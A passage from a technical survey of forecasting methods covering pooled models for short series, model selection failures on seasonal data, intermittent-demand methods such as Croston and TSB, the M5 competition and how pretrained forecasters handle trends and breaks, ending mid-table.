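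A linear model fitted to many short series at once can have enough training data even when each series alone has too little. Consider series of 24 monthly values and a model that predicts each value from the previous 13, which it needs to combine the latest value with the change at the same time last year. Each series supplies 11 rows of training data, too few to determine the model's 14 coefficients, but ten series supply 110. If all the series follow the same process, estimation error adds about 14/110, or 13%, to the expected squared error with ten series, 1.3% with 100 and 0.13% with 1,000.

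If the series follow different processes, adding more series still reduces the estimation error, but not the error from using shared coefficients. Montero-Manso and Hyndman point out that the shortest series also limits the memory. For example, one series of ten values rules out a memory of 13 unless the forecaster drops that series or fills in the missing values.

For a network with 5,000 weights, 455 series of this length would supply about one row per weight. A network can learn from fewer rows than it has weights if training is stopped early, so 455 is not a minimum. Simulations by Hewamalage and colleagues support the general argument. Pooled models were about as accurate on many short series from one process as on a single long series from it, while separate autoregressions were clearly worse on the short series. The simulated series shared a process, so the results don't show how many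 series a network needs in a collection as varied as M4.

### New products

A new product is the extreme case of a short series. It has no sales history, so ARIMA has no data to fit and even seasonal naive has no value to repeat. A network trained on many products can still forecast sales of the new one from what it has learned about the others. According to the survey *Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2020), such networks can predict seasonality for items with little or no history because they learn the pattern from the whole collection.

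When a product has no past sales, DeepAR's scale factor is 1 whether the product will sell ten units a week or 1,000. Any information about its likely sales has to come from other inputs, such as its category. *Mitigating Cold-start Forecasting using Cold Causal Demand Forecasting Model* (2023) gives an example from data centres, where planned machine usage can help to forecast the network traffic of a new Google service.

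The traditional alternative is an adoption curve, a formula in which sales grow quickly at first and then level off. *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that these curves rely on restrictive assumptions and need careful calibration soon after launch. Early sales contain little information about the level sales will eventually reach. Suppose a product sells 10 units in its first month, and monthly sales then grow by 50% multiplied by the unused share of a limit. Sales in the fifth month are 49 units if the limit is 1,000 and 50 if it is 2,000. Random variation would easily hide that difference, even though eventual sales are twice as high in the second case.

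The histories of older products can narrow the range of plausible limits, and a forecaster can use them without a network. For example, averaging the first-year sales of similar products also borrows information across series. The survey illustrates the networks' ability with forecasts for two products, which is too few to judge their accuracy. Beating ARIMA means little when there is no data to fit it to, so a fair test would compare a network with such an average on many launches.

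### Small collections of short series

A few dozen short series give a pooled network little data to train on. The survey describes networks as less useful where data are limited, such as in macroeconomic forecasting.

According to *Improving the Accuracy of Global Forecasting Models using Time Series Data Augmentation* (2020), recurrent networks need enough series to estimate their many parameters, but many collections contain only a limited number. The paper addresses this with data augmentation, which adds artificial series to the training data.

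Pretrained forecasters avoid this problem, and they clearly beat DeepAR on fev-bench, where many tasks contain only a few series. Beating small statistical models on very short series is a harder test.

### Correct models and estimable models

A model is correct, or correctly specified, if it has the same form as the process that produced the data. It is estimable if the series contains enough information to determine its coefficients. A correct model that is not estimable may forecast worse than a crude rule that has no coefficients to estimate.

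Ebrahim and colleagues found large failures of this kind on the two seasonal processes in their simulations, one from the ARIMA family and one from the exponential smoothing family. The table shows average MASE for histories of 24 to 200 months. The scaling is imprecise for the shortest histories, so comparisons within a column are more reliable than those between columns.

| Method | ARIMA data, 24 | 48 | 96 | 200 | Smoothing data, 24 | 48 | 96 | 200 |
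|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.32 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.15 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| AutoARIMA | 2.28 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| AutoETS | 3.60 | 1.72 | 2.41 | 1.09 | 3.03 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Theta | 4.15 | 1.94 | 2.91 | 4.16 | 3.15 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Average of the last three | 3.08 | 1.40 | 1.84 | 1.70 | 2.47 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

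With 24 months of smoothing data, AutoETS had 2.7 times the error of seasonal naive because it left out the season, even though its family of models contains the true process. It chose a seasonal model for none of the 200 smoothing series and for 8.5% of the ARIMA series. AutoARIMA never chose one for either type of series. With 48 months, both procedures chose seasonal models almost every time.

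The failure persisted with different software and different coefficients. Ebrahim and colleagues repeated the tests with R's versions of the procedures, which also almost never chose a seasonal model from two cycles. On the smoothing data, R's AutoETS had a MASE of 3.30. When the researchers drew new coefficients for every series, AutoETS still had about twice the error of seasonal naive.

The AICc penalty largely explains AutoETS's choice. Simple exponential smoothing has three parameters: the smoothing weight, the starting level and the noise variance. An additive season adds a second smoothing weight and 11 seasonal values (the twelfth follows from the others, since they sum to zero), for a total of 15. With 24 observations, the penalty is 90 points for the seasonal model and 7 for the simple one, so the seasonal model has the lower AICc only if it reduces the variance of the one-month-ahead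 errors by about 97%. With 48 observations, a reduction of 55% is enough, and with 96 observations, 27%.

An example is a monthly sales series that follows a fixed yearly wave, 10 units above the mean at its peak and 10 below at its trough, plus independent noise with a variance of 4. Simple exponential smoothing follows the wave best by repeating the latest value, which gives a one-month-ahead error variance of about 21. With two years of data, fitting a separate average for each month reduces the variance within the history to about 2. This 91% reduction is too small to offset the AICc penalty for the extra parameters, so the simple model has the lower AICc. With four years, the reduction is 86%, well above the 55% required, so the model with monthly averages has the lower AICc.

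However, the simple model is a poor choice for a 12-month forecast. Repeating the latest value for a whole year gives an average squared error of at least 58. Repeating last year's values gives 8, and averaging the two past values for each month gives 6. Most of this difference does not appear in the one-month-ahead errors that AICc depends on.

AutoARIMA has a similar difficulty. Seasonal differencing reduces 24 monthly values to 12 yearly changes, one for each calendar month. Any seasonal coefficients must then be estimated from those 12 changes.

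With four or more yearly cycles of history, AutoARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on the seasonal ARIMA data and 4% to 12% more accurate on the smoothing data. The ranking therefore reverses somewhere between two and four years of history, but the experiment included no lengths in between.

More data does not help a model of the wrong form. In the seasonal ARIMA process, the seasonal pattern drifts slowly, but Theta estimates one fixed pattern from the whole history, so its MASE rose from 1.94 with 48 months of data to 4.16 with 200. AutoETS did poorly with 96 months for a different reason, an optimisation fault in the Python software. The R version's MASE with 96 months was 1.04.

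Seasonal naive did well partly because Ebrahim and colleagues gave it the true length of the cycle. When they withheld it in the experiment with new coefficients, seasonal naive's MASE on 24 months of seasonal ARIMA data rose from 1.09 to 4.26, against 1.45 for TimesFM-3 and 2.30 for AutoARIMA. A forecaster with monthly data normally knows that any yearly cycle has 12 months, but not whether a given series is seasonal. In a mixed collection, using seasonal naive for every series would add noise to the forecasts of the non-seasonal ones.

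### ARIMA with known orders

The failures on short series could come from choosing the wrong model or from estimating its coefficients badly. Ebrahim and colleagues gave an ARIMA model the true number of terms, and it beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 settings, which helps to separate the two causes.

On the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes with constant noise, AutoARIMA's error was 10% to 14% higher when it had to choose the number of terms from a series of 24 values than when the number was known. For the simplest process, an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.7, MASE was 1.35 with the number of terms known, 1.42 for TimesFM-3 and 1.49 for AutoARIMA. Much of AutoARIMA's loss on short series therefore comes from choosing the model. Twenty-four values were enough to estimate one autoregressive coefficient fairly well, but often too few for AutoARIMA to select the right terms.

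The researchers draw no conclusion from the check for seasonal ARIMA series covering only two seasonal cycles (24 values), where 156 of the 200 fits failed to converge even with the true number of terms. A series this short may not contain enough data to estimate a model, even when the model's correct form is known.

In practice, nobody knows the true number of terms, but other series can help predict it, as in MetaARIMA. Pretraining may give a network a similar advantage by teaching it which patterns are common, although the simulations cannot establish why TimesFM-3 does well.

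### Real series with shortened histories

Ebrahim and colleagues also tested the effect of length by shortening the histories of their 1,000 monthly M4 series. Each method forecast the same 18 months from the last 24, 48 or 96 values, or from the full history, which had a median of 281 values. All scores use the naive errors from the full history as the denominator, so they are comparable across columns.

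| Method | Full history | Last 96 | Last 48 | Last 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.956 | 1.027 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.929 | 0.942 | 0.961 | 1.046 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.917 | 0.935 | 0.952 | 1.087 |
| Average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 0.929 | 0.947 | 0.955 | 1.096 |
| AutoETS | 0.966 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.129 |
| Theta | 1.006 | 1.003 | 1.011 | 1.150 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.971 | 0.965 | 1.023 | 1.158 |
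| AutoARIMA | 0.939 | 0.979 | 1.019 | 1.175 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

With 24 values of history, TimesFM-3's error was 11% lower than AutoARIMA's and 5% lower than the statistical average's. With 48 values, the average matched TimesFM-3's accuracy. Shortening the full history to 24 values raised AutoARIMA's error by 25%, the average's by 18% and TimesFM-3's by 13%. The researchers did not test whether the differences at 24 values were statistically significant.

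The failures are much milder on the M4 series than in the simulations, where TimesFM-3's error on 24 months of seasonal ARIMA data was 42% lower than AutoARIMA's. The M4 series mix trends, seasons and irregular movements, so leaving out the season usually raises the error less. Seasonal naive was the worst method on the M4 series, though it was the best on the simulated seasonal series with two cycles.

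Not every pretrained model did well on the shortest histories, which had 24 values. Chronos-Bolt was less accurate on them than AutoETS and Theta, even though its predecessor's training data included the earlier parts of monthly M4 series. Averaging the forecasts of three statistical methods took little extra computation, and the average was more accurate than each of the three at 24, 48 and 96 values.

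All 1,000 series had at least ten years of history before the researchers shortened them. The last two years of an established series may be steadier than the first two years of a new product or shop, so every method could have larger errors on series that are short because they are new.

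## Sparse series with many zeros

A long series can contain as little information as a short one if most of its values are zero. A spare part that sells in one month out of ten has only about six sales in five years. Such series are common in business but absent from M4. *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020) reviewed six contests on Kaggle, a data science competition platform. In four of them, more than 98% of the series contained zeros.

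### Why ARIMA and ordinary networks fit badly

Suppose a spare part has a 30% chance of being in demand each month, regardless of earlier months. When there is demand, its size is 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean 4, or five units on average. Demand therefore averages 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units a month, with a variance of 6.45.

Past values do not help to predict this part's demand, so a well-chosen ARIMA model forecasts about 1.5 every month. That is a good estimate of the mean, but the predicted range is poor because ARIMA models usually assume normally distributed errors. A normal distribution with this mean and variance assigns a 28% probability to negative demand and zero probability to a demand of exactly zero, which occurs in 70% of months. The textbook section *Time series of counts* says that treating counts as continuous hardly matters when they are at least 100, but matters when they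 are 0, 1 or 2.

Exponential smoothing also forecasts too high just after a sale, as Croston described in 1972. For an item that averages 5 units per sale and 1.5 units per month, a smoothing weight of 0.2 gives an average forecast just after a sale of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.2, which is 47% too high. The forecast then falls every month until the next sale. The survey *Forecasting* calls this "issue point" bias. A company that reorders just after each sale will therefore use forecasts that are too high on average.

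A neural network trained to minimise absolute error learns to predict the median, which is zero whenever the chance of a sale is below 50%. Scaling each series by its mean can also produce extreme inputs. If a part sells five units once in 50 months, its mean is 0.1, and that sale becomes an input of 50. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues (2026), in *Intermittent time series forecasting*, therefore divide each series by the mean of its non-zero values.

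### Croston's method and its corrections

Croston's method smooths the size of demand and the interval between demands separately, and updates them only when demand occurs:

ẑ ← αz + (1 − α)ẑ

q̂ ← αq + (1 − α)q̂

forecast = ẑ/q̂

Here z is the latest demand, q is the number of months since the previous one, and ẑ and q̂ are their smoothed values. The table shows the method applied to ten months with α = 0.2, starting from the first demand, alongside simple exponential smoothing and TSB, a later variant explained below. Each forecast is for the following month.

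| Month | Demand | Smoothed size | Smoothed interval | Croston forecast | Exponential smoothing | TSB probability | TSB forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | | | | | |
| 2 | 0 | | | | | | |
| 3 | 5 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 0 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 0.27 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.67 | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.07 |
| 6 | 0 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.67 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
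| 7 | 7 | 5.40 | 3.20 | 1.69 | 2.08 | 0.34 | 1.82 |
| 8 | 0 | 5.40 | 3.20 | 1.69 | 1.67 | 0.27 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 3 | 4.92 | 2.96 | 1.66 | 1.93 | 0.42 | 2.04 |
| 10 | 0 | 4.92 | 2.96 | 1.66 | 1.55 | 0.33 | 1.63 |

In month 7, for example, the smoothed size becomes 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.4 and the smoothed interval becomes 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.2. Croston's forecast barely changes, while the exponential smoothing forecast falls to 0.85 and then rises to 2.08.

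Croston's forecasts are still slightly too high on average, because dividing by an uncertain number introduces a bias. If the smoothed interval is equally likely to be 2 or 4, its average is 3, but the average of 1/2 and 1/4 is 0.375, which is more than 1/3. To correct this, the Syntetos–Boylan approximation (SBA) multiplies the forecast by 1 − α/2. For the example series, it lowers the final forecast from 1.66 to 1.50. The correction is wrong for series without zeros. *Intermittency and Obsolescence* (2014) points out that SBA then multiplies the exponential smoothing forecast by 1 − α/2, which makes it 10% too low when α is 0.2.

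Another weakness is that Croston's forecast never changes if demand stops for good. *Forecasting Intermittent Demand by Hyperbolic-Exponential Smoothing* (2013) notes that this may go unnoticed when software handles many thousands of items. The Teunter–Syntetos–Babai method (TSB) replaces the interval with a smoothed probability of demand, which it updates every month. If the part in the table never sells again, the TSB forecast falls to 0.11 after another year, while Croston's stays at 1.66. But TSB, like exponential smoothing, reacts to every month without a sale. A smaller smoothing weight reduces this reaction but also makes TSB slower to respond when an item becomes obsolete.

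Croston-type methods forecast average demand but not the probability of each possible level of demand, which a company needs to decide how much spare stock to hold. According to *Intermittent Demand Forecasting with Renewal Processes* (2020), the models Croston suggested as a basis for his method allow negative and fractional demand.

### How the error measure decides the winner

For the spare part with a 30% chance of demand, the median is 0 and the mean is 1.5. Forecasting each of them every month gives these expected errors:

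| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 6.45 |

When demand is zero in 70% of months, raising the forecast from 0 to 1 increases the absolute error by one unit in those months and reduces it by one unit in the other 30%. A forecast of zero therefore has the lower average absolute error and the lower MASE, even though a shop that followed it would order nothing and run out of stock. Squared error gives more weight to the large misses when demand occurs, and it is lowest when the forecast equals the mean.

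Demand for this spare part follows the intermittent process in the simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, where TimesFM-3 had a lower MASE than all the general-purpose methods. They added six methods designed for intermittent demand, including SBA, TSB and two versions of Croston's method, as well as some very simple benchmarks. The table gives the range of results over the four series lengths. RMSSE, the root mean squared scaled error, is the counterpart of MASE for squared errors. Bias is the average of forecast minus outcome, on the same scale as MASE. "Past values" uses the mean of the history as its point forecast and the history's percentiles as its predicted distribution.

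| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Bias | Quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 | −0.72 to −0.67 | – |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 | −0.67 to −0.57 | 0.288–0.325 |
| TimesFM-3, average of its nine percentiles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 | −0.06 to −0.01 | 0.288–0.325 |
| SBA | 0.921–1.025 | 0.694–0.763 | −0.04 to 0.05 | – |
| AutoARIMA | 0.924–0.996 | 0.698–0.765 | −0.05 to −0.03 | 0.341–0.380 |
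| Past values | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 | −0.07 to −0.02 | 0.282–0.314 |

TimesFM-3 beat all six specialised methods on MASE at every length, but always forecasting zero did better still. The naive method, which repeats the latest value, also narrowly beat TimesFM-3 on 65% to 72% of the series. The latest value is usually zero, so the naive method forecasts zero throughout on most series. The specialised methods beat TimesFM-3 on RMSSE.

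Averaging TimesFM-3's nine forecast percentiles, instead of using the median as the point forecast, removed almost all the bias and made the model about as accurate as SBA on RMSSE. The network was unchanged, so its poor result on squared error came from using the median.

AutoARIMA's point forecasts were about as accurate as SBA's, but its predicted distribution was much worse than TimesFM-3's because it assumes normal errors and allows negative demand. The percentiles of past values had a slightly lower quantile loss than TimesFM-3 at every length, so pretraining gave no advantage here over a simple summary of the history. That summary suits this process because demand in one month does not depend on earlier months. If sales came in clusters or were seasonal, a model could improve on it.

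Some decisions, such as which days to schedule service visits, depend on when demand is likely to occur, not on how large it is. *When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested how well 12 pretrained forecasters rank the next 64 days or hours by the likelihood of activity. They used five sparse collections covering retail sales, online purchases, taxi pickups and Wikipedia page views. On a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 a perfect one, no pretrained point forecast beat a simple reference, such as a seasonal profile of the same history, by more than 0.031.

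Seven of the 12 networks use the median as their point forecast. The median is zero whether the chance of activity is 1% or 49%, so it cannot rank those periods by how likely activity is. For six of the networks, Schoess and von Wangenheim trained a simple linear classifier on the network's internal values to predict activity. The classifier ranked periods better than the network's own point forecast in 29 of 30 cases. In three of the five collections, the best of these classifiers also beat boosted trees trained directly on the history. The networks' internal values therefore contained useful information about timing that their point forecasts left out.

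### Accuracy and stock levels

Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, tested how well 38 forecasting methods work for managing stock. They used a logistics company's data on monthly demand for spare parts, in which 70% of the values were zero. They set stock levels from each method's forecasts using the same rule, then replayed 20,330 real orders, counting an order as filled only if every part in it was available.

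| Method | MASE | Orders filled | Stock relative to naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 0.80 | 56% | 0.96 |
| Chronos-Bolt (small) | 0.90 | 57% | 0.54 |
| TimesFM | 1.04 | 54% | 0.37 |
| Naive | 1.15 | 63% | 1.00 |
| TSB | 1.51 | 79% | 1.22 |
| Croston | 3.38 | 86% | 1.42 |

The MASE in this table divides the error in total demand over six months by the error of a forecast based on the average of the last three months. This differs from the usual definition.

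The more accurate methods tended to fill fewer orders, with a correlation of −0.56 between the two rankings. Croston's method forecast too much demand on average and the pretrained networks too little, so it led to more stock than they did. Part of its advantage comes from using the same stocking rule for every method. When Chin and colleagues gave each method the safety margin that minimised its own costs, the correlation weakened to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. Even with the largest safety margin tested, TimesFM and the weighted moving average filled only 57% to 63% of orders. On a sample of M5 retail series with few zeros in the test period, the more accurate methods also gave better service, although on a different measure.

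Chin and colleagues traced the networks' low forecasts partly to how they rescale the data. Chronos-2 subtracts each series' mean, and the zeros pull that mean down. When the researchers subtracted the mean of the non-zero values instead, without retraining the network, the share of orders filled rose from 54% to 63%. MASE worsened from 0.83 to 0.95, so a company choosing by that measure would have rejected the change.

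### The M5 competition

The M5 competition, held on Kaggle in 2020, was the first of the M competitions to include series with many zeros. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes its design and results. The data were daily unit sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten American stores, or 30,490 product–store series. Together with totals by product, department, category, store and state, these made 42,840 series at 12 levels. The 5,507 teams had more than five years of history and forecast the next 28 days. They also received prices, holidays and other events, and the days on which each state allowed purchases with food benefits.

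The organisers based the score on RMSSE because absolute errors would have favoured forecasts close to zero. They weighted each series by its recent sales in dollars and gave the 12 levels equal weight, so the product–store series counted for only a twelfth of the score even though they were 71% of all series.

The winner, a student named YeonJun Im, used LightGBM, a fast version of boosted trees. Im trained 220 models on groups of series, such as all those from one store or department, and averaged six of them to forecast each series. The runner-up also used LightGBM but adjusted its forecasts to match the trends that N-BEATS predicted for the higher levels. The third-place team averaged 43 recurrent networks, and the next two teams used LightGBM. All five used pooled models and the additional variables.

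The table compares the winner and the third-placed networks with the organisers' benchmarks. The benchmarks forecast each product–store series separately and added up the results for the higher levels. Lower scores are better.

| Level | Series | Winner | Recurrent networks | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA | Croston | Winner's gain over exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 1 | 0.199 | 0.236 | 0.426 | 0.829 | 0.900 | 53% |
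| Store | 10 | 0.400 | 0.421 | 0.580 | 0.870 | 0.923 | 31% |
| Store and department | 70 | 0.573 | 0.600 | 0.728 | 0.938 | 0.983 | 21% |
| Product | 3,049 | 0.966 | 0.950 | 1.012 | 1.048 | 1.083 | 5% |
| Product and store | 30,490 | 0.884 | 0.875 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 3% |
| All 12 levels | 42,840 | 0.520 | 0.536 | 0.671 | 0.908 | 0.957 | 22% |

Exponential smoothing was the best of the 24 benchmarks, and only 415 teams beat it. The winner's overall lead of 22% over exponential smoothing came mostly from the higher levels of aggregation, where few series contain zeros. For single products in single stores, the winner led by 3%, and the recurrent networks did slightly better.

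Small differences in accuracy on individual series can become large when the forecasts are added up. ARIMA was almost as accurate as exponential smoothing on the product–store series but had nearly twice its error on total sales, probably because it missed weekly patterns that were too weak to detect in single series. If sales in every series were 0.1 units higher on Saturdays, chance variation would hide the pattern in each one, but total sales would rise by about 3,000 units. A pooled model can learn such a pattern from all the series together.

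The organisers also tested two simple networks that did not use the additional variables. At the product–store level, a separate network for each series scored 0.943, and a single pooled network scored 0.920. Pooling seems to have helped, although the pooled network also received two summary statistics for each series. The pooled network was still slightly worse than exponential smoothing, so the winning teams' better results must depend on more than pooling.

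Makridakis and colleagues credit learning across series, nonlinearity and the additional variables, but the results do not separate their effects. In one benchmark, adding events and food-benefit days to exponential smoothing lowered the error on total sales by 25.5% but made no real difference at the product–store level. That benchmark forecast only total sales and divided the forecast among products by their recent shares, so it does not show how much a product's own price could improve the forecasts. Weighting the series by sales also affected the ranking, since the winner came 13th among the top 50 teams when each series counted equally.

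### Pooled and per-series models on real sparse data

The M5 results above are for point forecasts. A parallel M5 competition scored predicted distributions for the same series. Damato and colleagues compared the distributions predicted by pooled and per-series models on five real collections, using every series with at least one zero.

| Collection | Series | Values per series | Average interval between sales |
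|---|---|---|---|
| M5, product–store level | 30,490 | 1,941 days | 6.2 days |
| Online shop | 1,191 | 76 days | 10.1 days |
| Vehicle sales | 3,000 | 18 months | 1.3 months |
| Car parts | 2,493 | 45 months | 5.6 months |
| Royal Air Force spare parts | 5,000 | 72 months | 9.8 months |

The researchers gave the neural networks three alternative output distributions. The first, the negative binomial, which DeepAR also uses for counts, has a long upper tail but only one peak. For the example part, a negative binomial with the correct mean and variance puts the probability of zero at 52% instead of 70%. The second, a hurdle distribution, avoids this error by using one parameter for the chance of any sale and a shifted negative binomial for the number sold. The third, the Tweedie distribution, also combines a probability of exactly zero with a long tail, but its positive values can be fractional,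 so it can describe revenue as well as unit sales.

The per-series methods included the distribution of past values, iETS and TweedieGP. iETS is a version of exponential smoothing that forecasts the size and occurrence of demand separately, and TweedieGP is a Bayesian model that predicts a Tweedie distribution. Damato and colleagues left out Croston's method because it does not predict a distribution.

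The best pooled model was TiDE, a fairly small feed-forward network that forecasts the whole period at once. With the Tweedie distribution, it beat the per-series methods on every measure for M5 and generally beat them on the other collections. Its advantage was clearest between the 80th and 95th percentiles, which matter for setting stock levels. TweedieGP was competitive at the 99th percentile. The main exception was the Royal Air Force data, which combine many zeros with occasional very large orders. There, the distribution of past values gave the best RMSSE and the best forecasts of the 80th percentile.

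Larger networks did not do better. DeepAR and PatchTST were generally less accurate than TiDE, even though they also received calendar information and a label for each series. Autoformer, a more complex transformer, was the slowest model, and its accuracy varied widely over ten training runs. LightGBM's accuracy also varied widely, and it was slow to train because the researchers tried 100 combinations of settings. Its success with M5 point forecasts did not carry over to predicted distributions. The researchers used mostly default settings for the networks, so more tuning might have helped the larger ones.

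On the same laptop, TweedieGP, the best per-series model, took about ten times as long to train and forecast as TiDE, the pooled model. Forecasting with the distribution of past values took almost no time.

Much of the pooled models' advantage on these data did not require a nonlinear network. DLinear is a pooled model that is linear until the final step, which turns its output into a distribution. With the negative binomial distribution, its average loss was within 0.04 of TiDE's on four of the five collections, where typical losses were between about 1 and 3. On the fifth, the online shop, TiDE's loss was 0.30 lower. DLinear also beat the per-series methods on most of the percentile forecasts. On RMSSE, however, per-series methods beat DLinear on three of the five collections.

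## Series whose behaviour changes

In the *ModelRadar* comparison, the pooled network NHITS forecast non-stationary series best, while the Theta method did best on stationary ones. But series can be non-stationary in several ways, and a method that handles one kind of change well may fail on another.

Suppose a shop's sales rise by 2 units a month, and chance moves each month's sales about 3 units above or below this line. The deviations do not carry over, so a forecaster who knows the line will be off by about 3 units, whether the forecast is for next month or next year. In a random walk, every chance movement is permanent, so the errors grow with time. If the monthly movements have a standard deviation of 3, the best forecast has a typical error of 3 units after one month and 3 × √12 = 10.4 after 12. A few years of data may not show which process produced a series, but the forecasts differ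 after an unusually good month, because sales will probably fall back only if they follow the line.

A break is a sudden, lasting change. If a competitor closes and monthly sales jump from 100 to 120, earlier values no longer show the right level, though they may still show the right seasonal pattern. Growth can also level off gradually, for example when most potential customers already own a product, and past growth then overstates future growth.

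If the competitor closes next month, the shop's past sales contain no sign of it. A forecasting method can only allow for such events by widening its predicted range. With a 2% chance of a jump each month, the chance of at least one in the next year is 1 − 0.98¹² = 22%. A single five-year series has a 30% chance of containing no jumps, which would leave no examples for estimating this risk, but a collection of thousands of series contains many. A pooled model could therefore learn how common jumps are, though not when the next one will come. When a network seems to predict individual shocks, leaked data may be the reason, as in the experiment on the S&P 500 index in 2020.

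### What differencing fixes

Differencing turns a steady trend into a constant average change, and a random walk into a series of unrelated changes. A jump in level from 100 to 120 becomes a single unusual change of 20, and later changes look like those before the jump. Forecasts built from the changes start from the latest value, near 120. If the jump came after 17 of 24 months, the average of the whole history would be only about 106.

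A forecast that starts from the latest value carries that value's noise forward. If sales vary around a fixed level with a variance of 4, repeating the latest value gives an expected squared error of 8, while a long average gives little more than 4. Exponential smoothing, a special case of ARIMA with differencing, is a compromise between the two. With a smoothing weight of 0.2, the forecast is still 20 × 0.8⁷ = 4.2 units below the new level seven months after the jump. With a weight of 0.5, the gap is only 0.2 units, but when the level is stable, noise in the forecast adds 1.3 to the expected squared error, compared with 0.4 for a weight of 0.2.

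A linear model has to use the same weights in quiet periods and after a jump. A nonlinear model could switch to relying on the latest values when its input window contains a jump. To learn this, it needs many examples of such breaks, and one series rarely contains more than a few. A network may therefore need both nonlinearity and pooling across series to gain an advantage when breaks occur.

Differencing does not make exponential growth stationary, because the changes grow too. The series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 has changes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Adding the average change to the last value gives a forecast of 38.2, and repeating the latest change gives 48. If the forecaster takes logarithms first, every change equals log 2 and the forecast is 64, the correct next value.

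Differencing also does not correct for a change in the seasonal pattern. If Christmas shopping moves from December to November, a model with seasonal differencing repeats last year's pattern, so in the first year its forecasts are too low for November and too high for December.

### How networks rescale their inputs

Pretrained networks usually rescale a series instead of differencing it. A common method is to subtract the mean of the input values and divide by their standard deviation. The network forecasts on this scale, and the software then reverses both steps.

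For the window 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, the mean is 10.5 and the standard deviation is 10.8. The last value is 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the next two in the doubling, 64 and 128, are 4.9 and 10.9 above it. To continue the doubling, the network has to forecast values far outside the range of its inputs. Ebrahim and colleagues report that TimesFM-3 also removes a straight-line trend from strongly trending inputs. This helps with steady growth but less with doubling, because a line fitted to the six values reaches only 31 at the next step.

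Rescaling can also make exponential growth easier to learn. The window 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 becomes identical to 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600, 3,200, so a network can learn the pattern from series of any scale. Montero-Manso and Hyndman cite exponential growth as an example where rescaling loses no information.

The distance from a limit can also matter. Monthly sales of 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 units give the network the same inputs as sales of 160, 150, 140, 130, 120 and 110. If sales keep falling by 10 units a month, the first product reaches zero after one month, while the second can continue to decline for another six.

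A network can recover such information if it also receives the original scale. Adding the scale brought small average gains in the experiment by Montero-Manso and Hyndman described earlier. They tested this only with a network, because doubling all the inputs of a linear model just doubles its forecast. They note that MASE removes scale and that many benchmark collections mix units or use arbitrary ones. Scale could therefore help more than it did in these averages when a company's series all share a unit.

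Accuracy also depends on which values are used to calculate the mean and standard deviation for rescaling. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small NHITS network on synthetic series and applied it to hourly M4 series. The network always received the last 48 values. When these were rescaled by the mean and standard deviation of all the history supplied, the network's error was 2.4 times that of seasonal naive with 96 hours of history and 5.4 times with the full history. When the mean and standard deviation were calculated from the 48 input values alone, the ratio stayed close to 2 at every history length.

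Rescaling therefore explained why longer histories made the forecasts worse, but not why the network did worse than seasonal naive. Much of that failure occurred because few of the synthetic training series had a daily cycle. Adding such cycles lowered the network's error by 43% to 62%.

### Drift, breaks and slowing growth in simulations

Ebrahim and colleagues simulated nine processes, three of which show how methods handle different kinds of change. The first is a random walk with a small upward drift, whose changes are related to one another. In the second, the level jumps by ten times the standard deviation of the noise after 70% of the history. In the third, values rise from 20 towards 200 along an S-shaped curve, growing fastest 60% of the way through the combined history and forecast period. The table shows average MASE over 12 steps.

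| Process and length of history | Last value repeated | Theta | AutoETS | AutoARIMA | Average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, 24 | 4.41 | 4.48 | 4.89 | 5.28 | 4.66 | 4.66 |
| Drift, 48 | 4.25 | 4.18 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 4.31 | 4.27 |
| Drift, 96 | 4.13 | 4.14 | 3.94 | 3.94 | 3.87 | 4.02 |
| Drift, 200 | 4.51 | 4.43 | 4.28 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.30 |
| Break, 24 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
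| Break, 48 | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Break, 96 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Break, 200 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Slowing growth, 24 | 5.42 | 3.18 | 1.27 | 1.08 | 1.68 | 1.14 |
| Slowing growth, 48 | 4.24 | 2.26 | 1.60 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
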